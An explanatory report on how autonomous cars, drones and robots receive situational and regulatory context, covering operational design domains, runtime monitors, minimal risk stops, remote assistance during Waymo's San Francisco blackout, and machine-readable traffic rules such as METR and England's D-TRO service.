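# Supplying situational and regulatory context to autonomous machines in the physical world

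## What a machine acting in the world needs to be told

Driverless cars, drones and mobile robots choose their own movements using data from their cameras, radar and other sensors, along with maps, traffic law, weather warnings and road closure notices from people and organizations. Sensors measure shapes, distances and motion, which cannot show that a street becomes one-way at seven in the morning or that a fire chief has just ordered traffic out of a district. Road agencies, regulators and the machine's operator have to deliver such facts in a form the machine can use, while they are still true.

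Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the road, where driverless vehicles already operate in large numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company, Alphabet's self-driving unit, had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, covering more than four million miles a week.

Suppose one of these cars is driving at eleven at night on a route that leads from a city street up a ramp onto the freeway. A road crew has closed the ramp until morning for planned works, with a sign and a row of cones at the entrance and trucks and a paving machine further up. This situation is ordinary. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway works six times, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

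The car needs its own position, precisely enough to distinguish the ramp from the street beside it, and satellite positioning matched to a stored map can supply that. It also needs to be told of the closure and its hours. The sign shows the closure at the last moment, but the road agency's published list of works could have supplied both days earlier. Because the trucks and the people on foot move, only the car's own sensors can place them accurately at that instant. The car also needs to be told what the sign and cones legally require a driver to do, which is set out in a statute.

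### Situational and regulatory context

Situational context is information about a place and its present conditions, such as a paving machine on a ramp, a flood, or a child in the room. Regulatory context is the rules that apply to the machine at a given place and time, from a statute to a closure order for a single night. The machine needs both because either can give it a reason to stay out when the other does not. At four in the morning the road crew may have gone home and left the ramp empty and drivable, but the closure still applies until someone lifts it. A flooded underpass is dangerous to enter, though there may be no rule against it.

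Situational and regulatory context also depend on each other. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-644. Obedience to and required traffic control devices*, a driver must obey an official sign or signal unless a traffic or police officer directs otherwise. Part B of the statute, which FindLaw's *Obedience to and required traffic control devices* reprints, bars enforcement of a rule that requires a sign if the sign was out of position or not legible enough for "an ordinarily observant person" to see. Whether a rule applies can therefore depend on the sign's position and legibility, and on whether an officer is directing traffic.

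Other rules cannot be detected at the roadside. Arizona provisions that do not mention signs apply even where none is posted. Some rules bind only one company, and a camera cannot detect those either. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, an announcement from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes a power to limit a single operator's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it may drive.

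### Four ways the information arrives

The machine can sense a fact for itself, which engineers call on-board perception. This information is only a fraction of a second old and includes things nobody has reported, such as a cone that the wind has knocked over. Perception typically fails when the sensors register an object but the software misjudges what it is. It is also limited to the line of sight. A closure sign may come into view when a car has little room left to react. Arizona forbids drivers to cross the gore, the painted wedge between a ramp and the through road, so a car that reacts late may have no lawful way to cut back across it.

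A stored map covers areas beyond the machine's line of sight and works without a data connection. It suits things that change slowly, like lane layouts. Its characteristic fault is staleness, the delay between a change in the world and the machine learning of it. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an indoor map that takes account of this. The system, Thea, uses a language model to direct robots that fetch and tidy objects. It records every object seen, with a rough position, a confidence score and the time of the last sighting. The time helps the model judge how far to trust an entry, and its standing instructions cover when to look again instead of relying on an old one. If a search of the record finds no power bank, the robot opens likely drawers before concluding that there is none.

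A feed is a stream of data that someone outside sends to the machine or its operator. The *Lane Closure System*, run by California's transport department, Caltrans, is a good example for the ramp scene. Every five minutes it publishes all approved closures for the next seven days, along with current lane, ramp and road closures. The data is free and comes in common file formats. A record can hold the coordinates of the closure and the direction of travel of the affected ramp. An operator could use this data to plan around the works before the crew set out any cones.

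Feeds fail when their records don't match the road. Caltrans has a category of "intermittent" closures, in which crews shut and reopen lanes at unscheduled times, usually to move large equipment. The record for such a closure gives the period during which a lane may be closed, but not whether it is closed at any particular minute. Caltrans's published field list allows even the coordinates to read "Not Reported". The five-minute cycle limits only part of the delay, since someone has to enter the change beforehand and the operator's computers have to fetch it afterwards. The operator also has to choose to use the feed. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Memo AVIM 2026* (2026) encourages makers of driverless cars to use the Caltrans data but does not require it.

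The last source is a person on the spot. Caltrans' *Terms and Definitions* describes roadworks with one-way traffic, where flaggers stop vehicles in both directions and then direct motorists to wait or continue. That instruction may be only two seconds old, so no map or data stream is likely to include it. If a police officer gives it, Arizona law ranks it above the sign. The instruction comes as a gesture or a shout, which the machine has to detect and interpret. The machine also has to determine whether the person has the authority to give it.

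People are also sometimes wrong about their own surroundings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) includes test cases in which users do not realise that a request is dangerous, and one of the hazards is an induction cooker with an empty pot on it. "Turn on the cooker" is a harmless instruction in most kitchens, so a robot that relies on the instruction alone will miss the danger from the empty pot.

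### Where context enters the machine

How these facts affect a machine's behaviour depends on how it is built. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of driving, to include detecting and classifying objects, planning manoeuvres, steering, and speeding up or slowing down. Engineers usually group these jobs as perception, planning and control. Perception software turns camera images and laser or radar returns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning software picks a path among them, and control software converts the path into steering and braking. The definition leaves out trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints, so choosing the route is a separate, higher-level task.

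Context can first affect what the car does during route planning. If the operator's routing software drops the ramp from its road network at nine in the evening, the car never comes near the cones and does not have to read a sign in the dark. This works only if the routing data match the road.

A hard limit on motion, such as a speed cap or a geofence (a mapped area that the machine must not enter or must not leave), acts later and more forcibly. Just before a robot running Thea drives, a program outside the language model measures the free space around the robot, shortens the movement to the distance available, and blocks it if no direction is clear. The language model cannot skip this check. Engineers call a separate check that examines a proposed action and can block it a guardrail. Guardrails need rules they can compute, such as "keep forty centimetres from any obstacle" rather than "be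 considerate around the works crew".

Machines that use a language model, or a vision-language model, which takes images as well, can also get context through the prompt, the material the model reads before it decides. Thea rebuilds the prompt before every action. It keeps stable facts, such as the robot's dimensions and its user's preferences, and adds to a log of instructions and results. It replaces the camera images and the summary of the object map each time so that the model does not act on outdated information. Local rules are stored in text files called skills, one of which covers tidying a desk, including what to remove and what to leave. Adding a house rule means editing a file, with no retraining.

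A prompt is weak because nothing enforces it. Wang and colleagues describe a skill as advice, "text the model reads and may weigh", and they put rules that the model must never be trusted to follow into the guardrail code instead. The ramp closure could go in either place. A line in the prompt would probably influence a capable model, but deleting the road or adding a geofence would enforce the closure regardless of how the model interpreted it.

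Training, the process that fixes a model's general abilities before anyone uses it, is the slowest way to give a machine context. Sun and Zhang note that vision-language-action models, which learn to turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements, need new data and further training whenever the task or the platform changes. General-purpose models that write robot-control code on the spot do not need this retraining. Training suits knowledge that holds everywhere, such as what a traffic cone is for, but it cannot tell a machine about a road closure that begins tonight. Changes to onboard software are also slow to reach machines. Waymo took from 16 to 29 June 2026 to install its construction-zone remedy across the affected fleet, and Caltrans would have refreshed its closure list more than 3,000 times in that period.

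### Why a physical action is different

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs. It works under permission rules and often inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer that limits the damage it can do. A bad edit to a file is usually reversible. Wang and colleagues point out that a sandbox cannot contain physical actions, and that many of them cannot be undone. Simulation can stand in for a sandbox during development, but it does not cover the room where the robot will work. Any check, and the information it relies on, must therefore come before the robot moves.

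A command on a computer returns a code for success or failure, but a gripper that closes returns nothing to show whether it is holding the cup. Thea therefore uses a second model to compare the camera view after each attempt with a short description of success. In a test on 90 moments from real robot runs, this model was correct 93.3% of the time. Its errors were all harmful ones, in which it counted failed or unfinished actions as successes.

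Even an imperfect judge of this kind helps a great deal when the robot can repeat a step. A robot that succeeds at each step of a five-step chore 80% of the time completes the chore with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With a judge that is right 93% of the time and up to five attempts at each step, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives 0.91. The calculation assumes that every retry has the same odds of success, which is reasonable for a dropped bottle that lands unbroken but not for a car that has entered a closed freeway at speed.

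### Stopping and asking for help

A driverless car that cannot safely continue is supposed to stop, reaching what is called a minimal risk condition. California DMV defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition, from the January 2026 draft of rules that the state adopted in April, replaced the phrase "low-risk operating condition", which did not strictly require a stop. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, lists typical causes, including a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, and departure from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker designed the system to operate.

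The form of the stop varies. In Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, for example, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault pulls onto the hard shoulder and switches on its hazard lights, while a slow town shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor stops where it is. United Nations drafts use the term "mitigated risk condition", and the guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows a stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. The UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

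A machine also needs context to choose where to stop. On the closed ramp, the crew may be working on the shoulder, and Arizona forbids parking in the gore unless the vehicle is so disabled that it cannot avoid stopping there.

A driverless car that is unsure what to do can also ask remote human staff for advice, which is called remote assistance. California distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a person at a distance brakes or steers in real time. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 vehicles. They answer requests from the driving software rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software may use or discard their advice. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way to staff in the United States and 250 to those abroad, so the connection adds little delay. The larger weakness is that the software has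 to detect its own uncertainty, so a car that mistakes a closed ramp for an open one will not ask for help.

How much remote assistants drive is in dispute. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Congress that it does not use remote driving. It said some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at two miles an hour to clear a lane, but none had done so in on-road operations. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that they should be judged on whether the car and its assistants are acceptably safe together. That seems the better test, since an assistant's wrong answer can put a car on the closed ramp whatever the assistant's job title. Outsiders can hardly apply it yet. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven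 US operators and found inconsistent safety practices and very little openness about what the assistants do.

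## Stating the conditions a machine may operate in and what it does outside them

Before anyone can supply a machine with context, its maker has to decide which conditions matter to it. For road vehicles, the maker writes these down as the operational design domain (ODD). The operational domain is wider and includes every condition the vehicle actually meets. A maker can exclude fog from the ODD, but its cars will eventually meet fog. The ODD has to be worded exactly enough for software to detect when a car has left it.

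The engineering society SAE defines the operational design domain (ODD) as a set of operating conditions, including "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions". Shakeri (2024) objects in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that SAE explains neither "operating condition" nor "restriction", so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. A shared vocabulary solves part of this problem.

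### The ISO 34503 vocabulary

ISO 34503, published by the International Organization for Standardization, provides a vocabulary for stating the conditions a driving system may operate in. ISO (2023) intends it mainly for level 3 and level 4 systems. A level 3 system drives but may call on a person in the driver's seat to take over, while a level 4 system has to stop the car without that help. The standard contains a hierarchy of attributes, which are measurable features of the surroundings, and a format for making statements about them.

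ISO (2022), the draft on which member countries voted, sorts the attributes into three classes:

- Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as zones, lanes, road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures.
- Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Scenery includes some features that change by the hour. A road whose traffic reverses direction at certain times and a bridge that opens for ships both count as scenery because they stay in the same place.

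The draft also specifies how much detail an ODD needs. If a maker lists an attribute without qualification, the ODD includes everything beneath it in the hierarchy, so "rainfall" includes a downpour. If the car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the ODD has to state that limit. Attributes can also depend on one another. In one of the draft's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain.

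*Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete sample ODD written with an earlier British taxonomy, BSI PAS 1883. Most of its statements are short, like "Included number of lanes is [1,∞]" or "Excluded particulates are [mist and fog]". Conditional statements come in pairs. For example, one line marks road works as conditional, and a later line excludes road works in a lane. A car with this ODD could therefore pass a crew working beside the road but could not drive through the paving works on the closed ramp.

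The sample begins by declaring its base state "permissive", which means the car may operate in any condition the text does not mention. It excludes light, medium and heavy rain but only heavy snow, so, read literally, it allows the car to drive in light snow but not in light rain. That is probably an oversight in an illustration, and an easy one to make in a long list. With a restrictive base state, which forbids whatever the text omits, the same oversight would prevent some trips in light snow but create no danger.

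### What the standards leave to the maker

ISO 34503 covers neither test procedures nor requirements for monitoring the attributes of an operational design domain (ODD). A manufacturer can therefore write an ODD that follows the standard and still sell a car that cannot check whether it is within that ODD. The draft does explain that the driving system has to compare current conditions with the ODD in near real time to decide when to stop or hand over to a driver, and that it should forecast an approaching limit early enough to act.

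A later document, ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025), covers the safety of the whole system, with guidance and requirements for design, verification, validation and operation after deployment. For vehicles in service, it covers field monitoring (collecting data from the fleet), software changes, repairs and the handling of crashes. It also has requirements for verifying safety assumptions that lie outside the driving system, and its worked examples include instructions to first responders and the organization of a robotaxi service. Field monitoring shows the maker how a fleet has behaved over weeks or months, but each car still needs to check many times a minute whether it is inside its ODD.

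### From written statements to a monitor

Shakeri, who works at the German Aerospace Center, gives that check a mathematical form. Each attribute A has a data type 𝒟, the set of values it can take. The operational domain, OD, is the set of all combinations of those values:

OD = 𝒟₁ × 𝒟₂ × … × 𝒟ₙ

Suppose the only attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is present (true or false). The OD then has 3 × 2 = 6 elements, such as (motorway, false).

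An interpretation assigns each attribute a value at a time t and a place (x, y). Together these values form the local operational domain, LOD(t, x, y). The LOD at the vehicle's present time and position is the current operational domain, COD. The LOD can also describe the next junction in ten minutes, so it can include weather forecasts and notices of planned works.

A statement compares one attribute with a value using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. A specification joins statements with ∧ ("and") and ¬ ("not"). Shakeri offers this example:

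Spec = (road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

The ODD is the set of all elements of the OD that make Spec true. A monitor evaluates Spec on the current values:

COD ∈ ODD ⟺ Spec(COD) = true

When the car turns onto a regional road, the first statement becomes false, which makes the whole specification false. Writing the rule as a formula also exposes loose wording. Shakeri's plain-English version permits speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula excludes 60 itself.

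The grammar can also express conditional limits. ISO's rain rule becomes (speed ≤ 70) ∧ ¬((rain = true) ∧ ¬(speed ≤ 40)), which limits speed to 70 in general and to 40 in rain. *VeriODD* (2025) does this translation in software, converting an ODD and the current conditions from a readable text format into one that an automatic logic solver can check.

Shakeri leaves duration and measurement error to later work, and both matter on the road. ISO's draft allows a limit such as "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall", which a monitor can apply only if it records recent values. Vreeswijk and colleagues argue that a momentary breach should not normally trigger a stop. They also want each limit to include a margin, so that the car can respond before it loses the ability to drive safely.

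The formal model also has no value for "unknown". An interpretation always supplies a value, but a camera may be dirty or a data feed down. Vreeswijk and colleagues take the strict view that a system cannot operate safely without a value it needs. That rule is sound for attributes that affect crash risk, but it makes the service only as reliable as its least reliable data source.

Even a correct monitor can return "true" in conditions that the car handles badly. Driving software learns from examples, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that the learned model covers some parts of the declared ODD poorly. For example, an ODD may include both snow and dusk even though the training data contained hardly any snowy evenings. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based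 aircraft landing, describes the same mismatch between the limits set for the whole system and the limits of the data used to train its learned parts. Makers therefore need a second monitor that tests whether the sensor data resemble the training data.

### Conditions the machine cannot measure for itself

A car can measure its own speed, the width of its lane and the distance to the vehicle in front, but it may be unable to judge how thick a fog bank is before driving into it. A roadside weather station inside the fog can measure the visibility and send it to the car, which can then compare it with its ODD. TM4CAD, a research project for Europe's national road authorities that ended in 2023, called this distributed ODD attribute value awareness. A project presentation published by Traficom (2022), the Finnish transport agency, includes planned road works and black ice among its examples.

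Vreeswijk and colleagues also count digital and organizational facts as ODD attributes. Their tables include mobile network capacity, traffic rules in digital form, the availability of remote human support, and places without satellite positioning. A car cannot determine most of these by sensing the road.

Early information leaves more ways to respond. If the operator learns before departure that part of a route will fall outside the ODD, it can choose another route, delay the trip or send a different vehicle. A car already under way can still divert, slow down or head for a parking area, but with only a few seconds' notice it may only be able to stop. Vreeswijk and colleagues therefore conclude that data suppliers have to update an attribute at intervals shorter than the time in which it can change significantly, which is about once a minute for visibility in fog.

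In the project's view, road authorities supply facts and the driving system decides whether it can continue. Other designs move some of that judgement off the vehicle. C-Roads, a European platform for connected road services, has a service through which road operators advise which levels of automation suit a stretch of road. NDS Association, a map-standards body, describes remote computers that send the car a finished clearance decision. All these arrangements need cooperation that is still limited. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, road operators know little about the ODDs of the vehicles they are supposed to inform. Vreeswijk and colleagues expected cars to rely entirely on their own sensors in the near term, and the developers they surveyed agreed.

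### A worked example: a pavement delivery robot

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) adapts the method from cars to farm machines, and it can work equally well for a small robot that carries groceries along city pavements at up to 1.5 metres a second. The figures below are invented, and a real maker would have to justify each one by testing.

| Attribute | Limit | Source | Maximum staleness | Response when unknown |
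|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the pavement | City allows robots on this street at this hour | City rules on the stored map | 24 hours | Keep out of the street and take another route |
| Closures and works | None in the next 200 m | City permit feed | 15 minutes | Slow to 0.5 m/s and rely on cameras |
| Clear width | At least 1.2 m | Robot's depth sensors | 0.5 seconds | Stop, then back up to the last wide point |
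| People nearby | At most six within 3 m | Robot's cameras | 0.5 seconds | Stand still at the edge of the pavement |
| Rain | At most 2.5 mm an hour | Weather service | 10 minutes | Halve speed and go to the nearest waiting place |
| Pavement temperature | Above 3 °C | City's surface sensors | 30 minutes | Finish the trip at half speed and start no other |
| Remote help | Answer within 30 seconds | Operator's call system | 1 minute | Finish any road crossing and start no other |
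| Battery | Enough to return, plus two hours' standing | Robot's battery sensor | 1 minute | Go to the nearest waiting place and alert staff |

The staleness limits depend on how fast each condition changes. In half a second the robot travels 0.75 metres. Braking at 1.5 m/s² from full speed takes another 0.75 metres (v²/2a = 2.25/3), so depth sensors with a five-metre range leave ample room. Pavement temperature changes slowly. If it falls by 2 °C an hour, a pavement at 3 °C reaches freezing after 90 minutes, so a reading that is 30 minutes old still leaves an hour to get the robot indoors.

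Staleness needs no special machinery in the monitor, because the age of a reading can be an attribute like any other:

(rain ≤ 2.5 mm/h) ∧ (age of rain reading ≤ 10 min)

Suppose a delivery robot may operate only while the latest rainfall reading is within its limit and no more than ten minutes old. The weather service reports 1.8 mm an hour at 16:00, which is within the limit, and the robot then loses its connection. It continues delivering until 16:10. After that the reading is too old, so the robot slows down and heads for a waiting place, although the rain may be no heavier. If the connection returns at 16:14 with a reading of 2.1 mm an hour, which is also within the limit, the robot resumes its trip.

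Every response in the last column involves more than switching off, which reflects a wider change in the research. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews work in which a fault leads to a reduced mode of driving where possible, and to a stop only where necessary. The row for remote help shows why this matters, since a robot that loses contact with its staff halfway across a road should reach the far kerb before it does anything else.

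### Choosing where to stop

When a car cannot continue even in a reduced mode, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that ends in the minimal risk condition. Vreeswijk and colleagues set out a ranking from ISO 23793, a standard then in preparation:

1. Move to the hard shoulder or a roadside parking place and stop there.
2. If that is impossible, move to the slowest lane the car can reach and brake gradually with the hazard lights on.
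3. If the car cannot change lanes, stop in the present lane in the same way.
4. If it can no longer steer reliably, brake in a straight line.

Braking should stay below 0.4 g, because a hard stop invites a collision from behind.

A "minimal risk" condition is the least risky one available at that moment, which may still be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that a stopped vehicle is not in a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which works through the case of an automated truck leaving its ODD, suggests counting how often a triggered manoeuvre reaches the minimal risk condition. A truck stopped in a live lane could count as a success by that measure, so the data also need to include where each vehicle stopped and for how long.

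Stops that are reasonable individually may also be harmful in combination. Vreeswijk and colleagues considered the "nightmare scenario" of many automated vehicles stopping at the same time and place and judged it highly improbable, because different makers' systems have different sensors and therefore different limits. That assumption does not hold for a robotaxi fleet, where hundreds of cars in one city run the same software and depend on the same staff.

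### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals. Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

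The first signals failed at about noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo did not explain why requests rose five hours after the first failures, though nightfall and evening traffic are plausible causes. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

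Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition, under which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo cautioned that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), both misreport the stops as about 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars in the area.

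The cars could handle intersections with dark signals, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the blackout. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. There was too little remote assistance. A small pool of assistants can serve a large fleet if cars run into difficulty at different times, but a blackout gives every car in the district the same difficulty at once.

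Even a modest overload produces long waits. If the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, then after half an hour 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. The waiting cars obstruct traffic, which probably creates more confusing situations and more requests.

Stopping the service did not clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m. Some of the cars obstructed ambulance and fire crews. Waymo could not reliably send cars home because its own facilities had lost power that afternoon. At 8:24 p.m. its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, texted the mayor that cars had pulled over or were heading back, according to Mass Transit's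 *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Mawakana added that in such congestion pulling over might sometimes be best. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Staff may have to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and that is hard for a system that handles each car separately.

Waymo added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. Staff can now also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. The company said in its blog post that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current fleet size.

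Marking the region is the more instructive change because it replaces thousands of separate questions with one piece of situational context. Like other situational context, the marking can go out of date. Power returns street by street, so a car still has to check whether each signal is lit. The alert is in effect an ODD monitor for the fleet. Vreeswijk and colleagues had already listed remote support as an attribute. If a limit had been set on its response time, it would have been exceeded at about 5 p.m., nearly an hour before Waymo suspended the service. Cars that had not yet reached a dark intersection could then have parked at the kerb.

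Outsiders cannot yet judge how much these changes help. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it could add remote assistants to meet demand, but it did not say how many staff it had added for surges. San Francisco also lacks the locations and durations of the December stops, which Waymo treats as confidential. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo told the state commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address.

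A blackout marker could not have prevented the next large failure. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, and the mayor took the matter up with the state. A minimum battery reserve like the one in the delivery robot's table, with an allowance for hours of standing still, would have sent the cars to a charger or a parking place while they could still move.

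## Publishing local rules in a form machines can read

The delivery robot in the worked example uses a stored map to learn whether a city allows robots on a given street. The companies that build such machines do most of the work of finding each city's rule, interpreting it and entering it on the map. According to ISO's *Management of Electronic Surface Transport Regulations (METR) Vision* (2021), a draft plan for publishing traffic rules as data, most countries have thousands of jurisdictions, and each developer has to encode the rules of every place its vehicles enter.

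### Why traffic law is hard to collect

Authorities often regulate the same machine differently. According to the draft plan, Pennsylvania let pavement delivery robots weigh up to 550 pounds in 2021, while Washington State capped them at 120. Pennsylvania's speed limit for them was 12 miles an hour and Florida's was 15.

Several authorities can also regulate the same place, so a driver in a university car park may have to follow national, city and university rules at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a technical report that grew out of the draft plan, lists airports, hospitals and harbours as similar cases because their owners can also impose rules.

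Many local rules exist mainly as legal text. In England, a council that wants to introduce a speed limit, a parking restriction or a one-way street makes a traffic regulation order, which is usually a paper document. Swindon Borough Council's *Traffic Regulation Orders* describes how the council advertises each approved order in the local press, puts a copy of the sealed order on its website for six weeks, and starts enforcement on the date the order takes effect.

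This routine suits residents who want to object to a parking ban, but it is a poor way to supply a map. According to the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, a guide to the British government's new data format, a 2018 review of councils' transport data found that the orders were slow to obtain and clean up, followed no standard machine-readable format, and could not be found in one central place. It also found that private companies were collecting the information by hand.

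Temporary orders make the rules harder to collect. Councils close roads for works and street parties, and try out new layouts under experimental orders. A company that had encoded all of a city's permanent orders would still miss these changes.

A machine could read an authority's rules from its road signs instead of its legal orders, but signs fade, vans and trees hide them, and some contradict each other. A sign can also differ from the order behind it. Suppose a bus lane is closed to other traffic from 7 to 9 on weekday mornings, and the council makes a new order extending the hours to 10. Until a crew replaces the sign, a car's camera can see only the old hours.

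### How METR moves a rule from the council to the car

The Management of Electronic Traffic Regulations (METR) is ISO's framework for turning existing rules into trustworthy data that machines can interpret, and for delivering that data from the authority to the vehicle. Governments still decide what the rules are and whether the electronic version has any legal force.

ISO is developing METR with the European standards body CEN as the ISO 24315 series, and published three parts in 2025. Part 1 is a vocabulary, and Part 2 is the technical report on who would use the system and what they need. Part 3, *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), sets requirements for the whole system and describes its architecture. Part 4 will set requirements for each component. Its catalogue entry, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), shows that an eight-week approval ballot opened on 26 August 2026,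 and Part 4 was still a draft in late October. The 2021 plan had suggested that the work might be complete by the end of 2024.

In the extended bus lane example, the council is the rule maker. Its order has to define its terms and specify where, when and to whom the rule applies. ISO gives "trucks" as an example of a term that needs defining. The bus lane order would have to define "bus" to make clear whether a hotel minibus may use the lane.

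The council or an outside company then translates the order into an electronic rule in a standard format. The rule carries the digital signature of the organization that approved it, so a vehicle can check where it came from. Because an outside company can misread an order, the 2021 plan calls for letting the council audit the stored version to confirm that it matches the law.

Next, a collector gathers the rules for an area or a purpose, such as all the weight limits in a region, and a disseminator delivers them. *Digital twin use cases* (Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen, 2025), a study for the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR), explains that these tasks can be done at national, regional or city level, and that one organization may do several of them.

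ISO separates three questions about delivery that people often confuse:

- Did the authority announce the rule well in advance, or did the rule take effect while vehicles still held an older set that counted as fresh?
- Does the rule arrive over a wide-area network or from a local transmitter, such as a roadside unit?
- Does the vehicle fetch the rule, or does the system push it to the vehicle?

The council knows the new bus lane hours weeks ahead, so a car can download them before it sets off. If the police close the same street at short notice, the system has to push the new rule, often from a nearby transmitter, to cars that have no indication their data is incomplete. ISO expects these two combinations of notice and delivery method to be typical, but the design allows any other.

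Inside the vehicle, software called an adapter receives the rules and determines which ones currently apply. This requires what ISO calls supporting data, such as the vehicle's position, the time, the current value of a variable speed limit, or rain on a road where rain lowers the limit. Some of this data has to come from the user, who may be the only one who knows that the car has a parking permit. At 9:40 on a Tuesday, the adapter sends the driving software the rule that the bus lane is closed, and at 10:00 it withdraws the rule.

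### When the data and the street disagree

The adapter also compares the electronic rules with the signs that the car's cameras read. In the bus lane example, the electronic rule ends at 10 but the plate shows 9, so the adapter sends a discrepancy report to a handler. Soni and colleagues suggest that the handler could be the carmaker or the disseminator, which can pass on the report without revealing whose car it was.

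If an electronic rule differs from a sign, the handler asks the translator to check the rule against the order. In this case, the electronic rule is correct and the plate is out of date. ISO's architecture links METR to the maintenance centre that installs signs, which reports whether it has put each rule into effect on the street, so the handler can find out that the new plate has not been installed yet.

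If users report that a road is impassable, the handler can inform the authority, which may then officially close the road. If all the cars of one make keep reporting errors that don't exist, the fault is probably in those cars, and the handler contacts the manufacturer. ISO also provides for an auditor who can examine what each component sent and received, for example when investigating a crash.

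This arrangement can work only if somebody has time to investigate. The adapter can report a mismatch only where it has something to compare, so if a rule applies without a sign, a mistake in the electronic version could go unnoticed for years.

METR is a framework that has mostly not been put into practice yet. Each region has to adapt it, and existing data formats, such as Europe's DATEX II for traffic information, can carry the METR rules that their fields support. ISO acknowledges that many places begin by publishing electronic rules as supplementary information with no legal force.

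### England's digital orders

England has gone further than most countries in building such a service, although its councils do not yet have to use it. Section 93 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply information about their orders in a set format. These are orders made under six sections of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which cover permanent, experimental and temporary orders, closures for events, and local speed limits. They do not include rules that apply without a local order, such as the ordinary 30 mph limit on streets with lighting, so a car also needs the national rules.

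The Department for Transport has built a central database, the Digital Traffic Regulation Order (D-TRO) service. Councils or their software suppliers upload a digital version of each order, and anyone can register and retrieve the data for free through an API, which lets one program request data from another. Councils still draft and make their orders outside the service. The government's guidance, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), describes a D-TRO as a digital extract of the legal order and "not a legal document".

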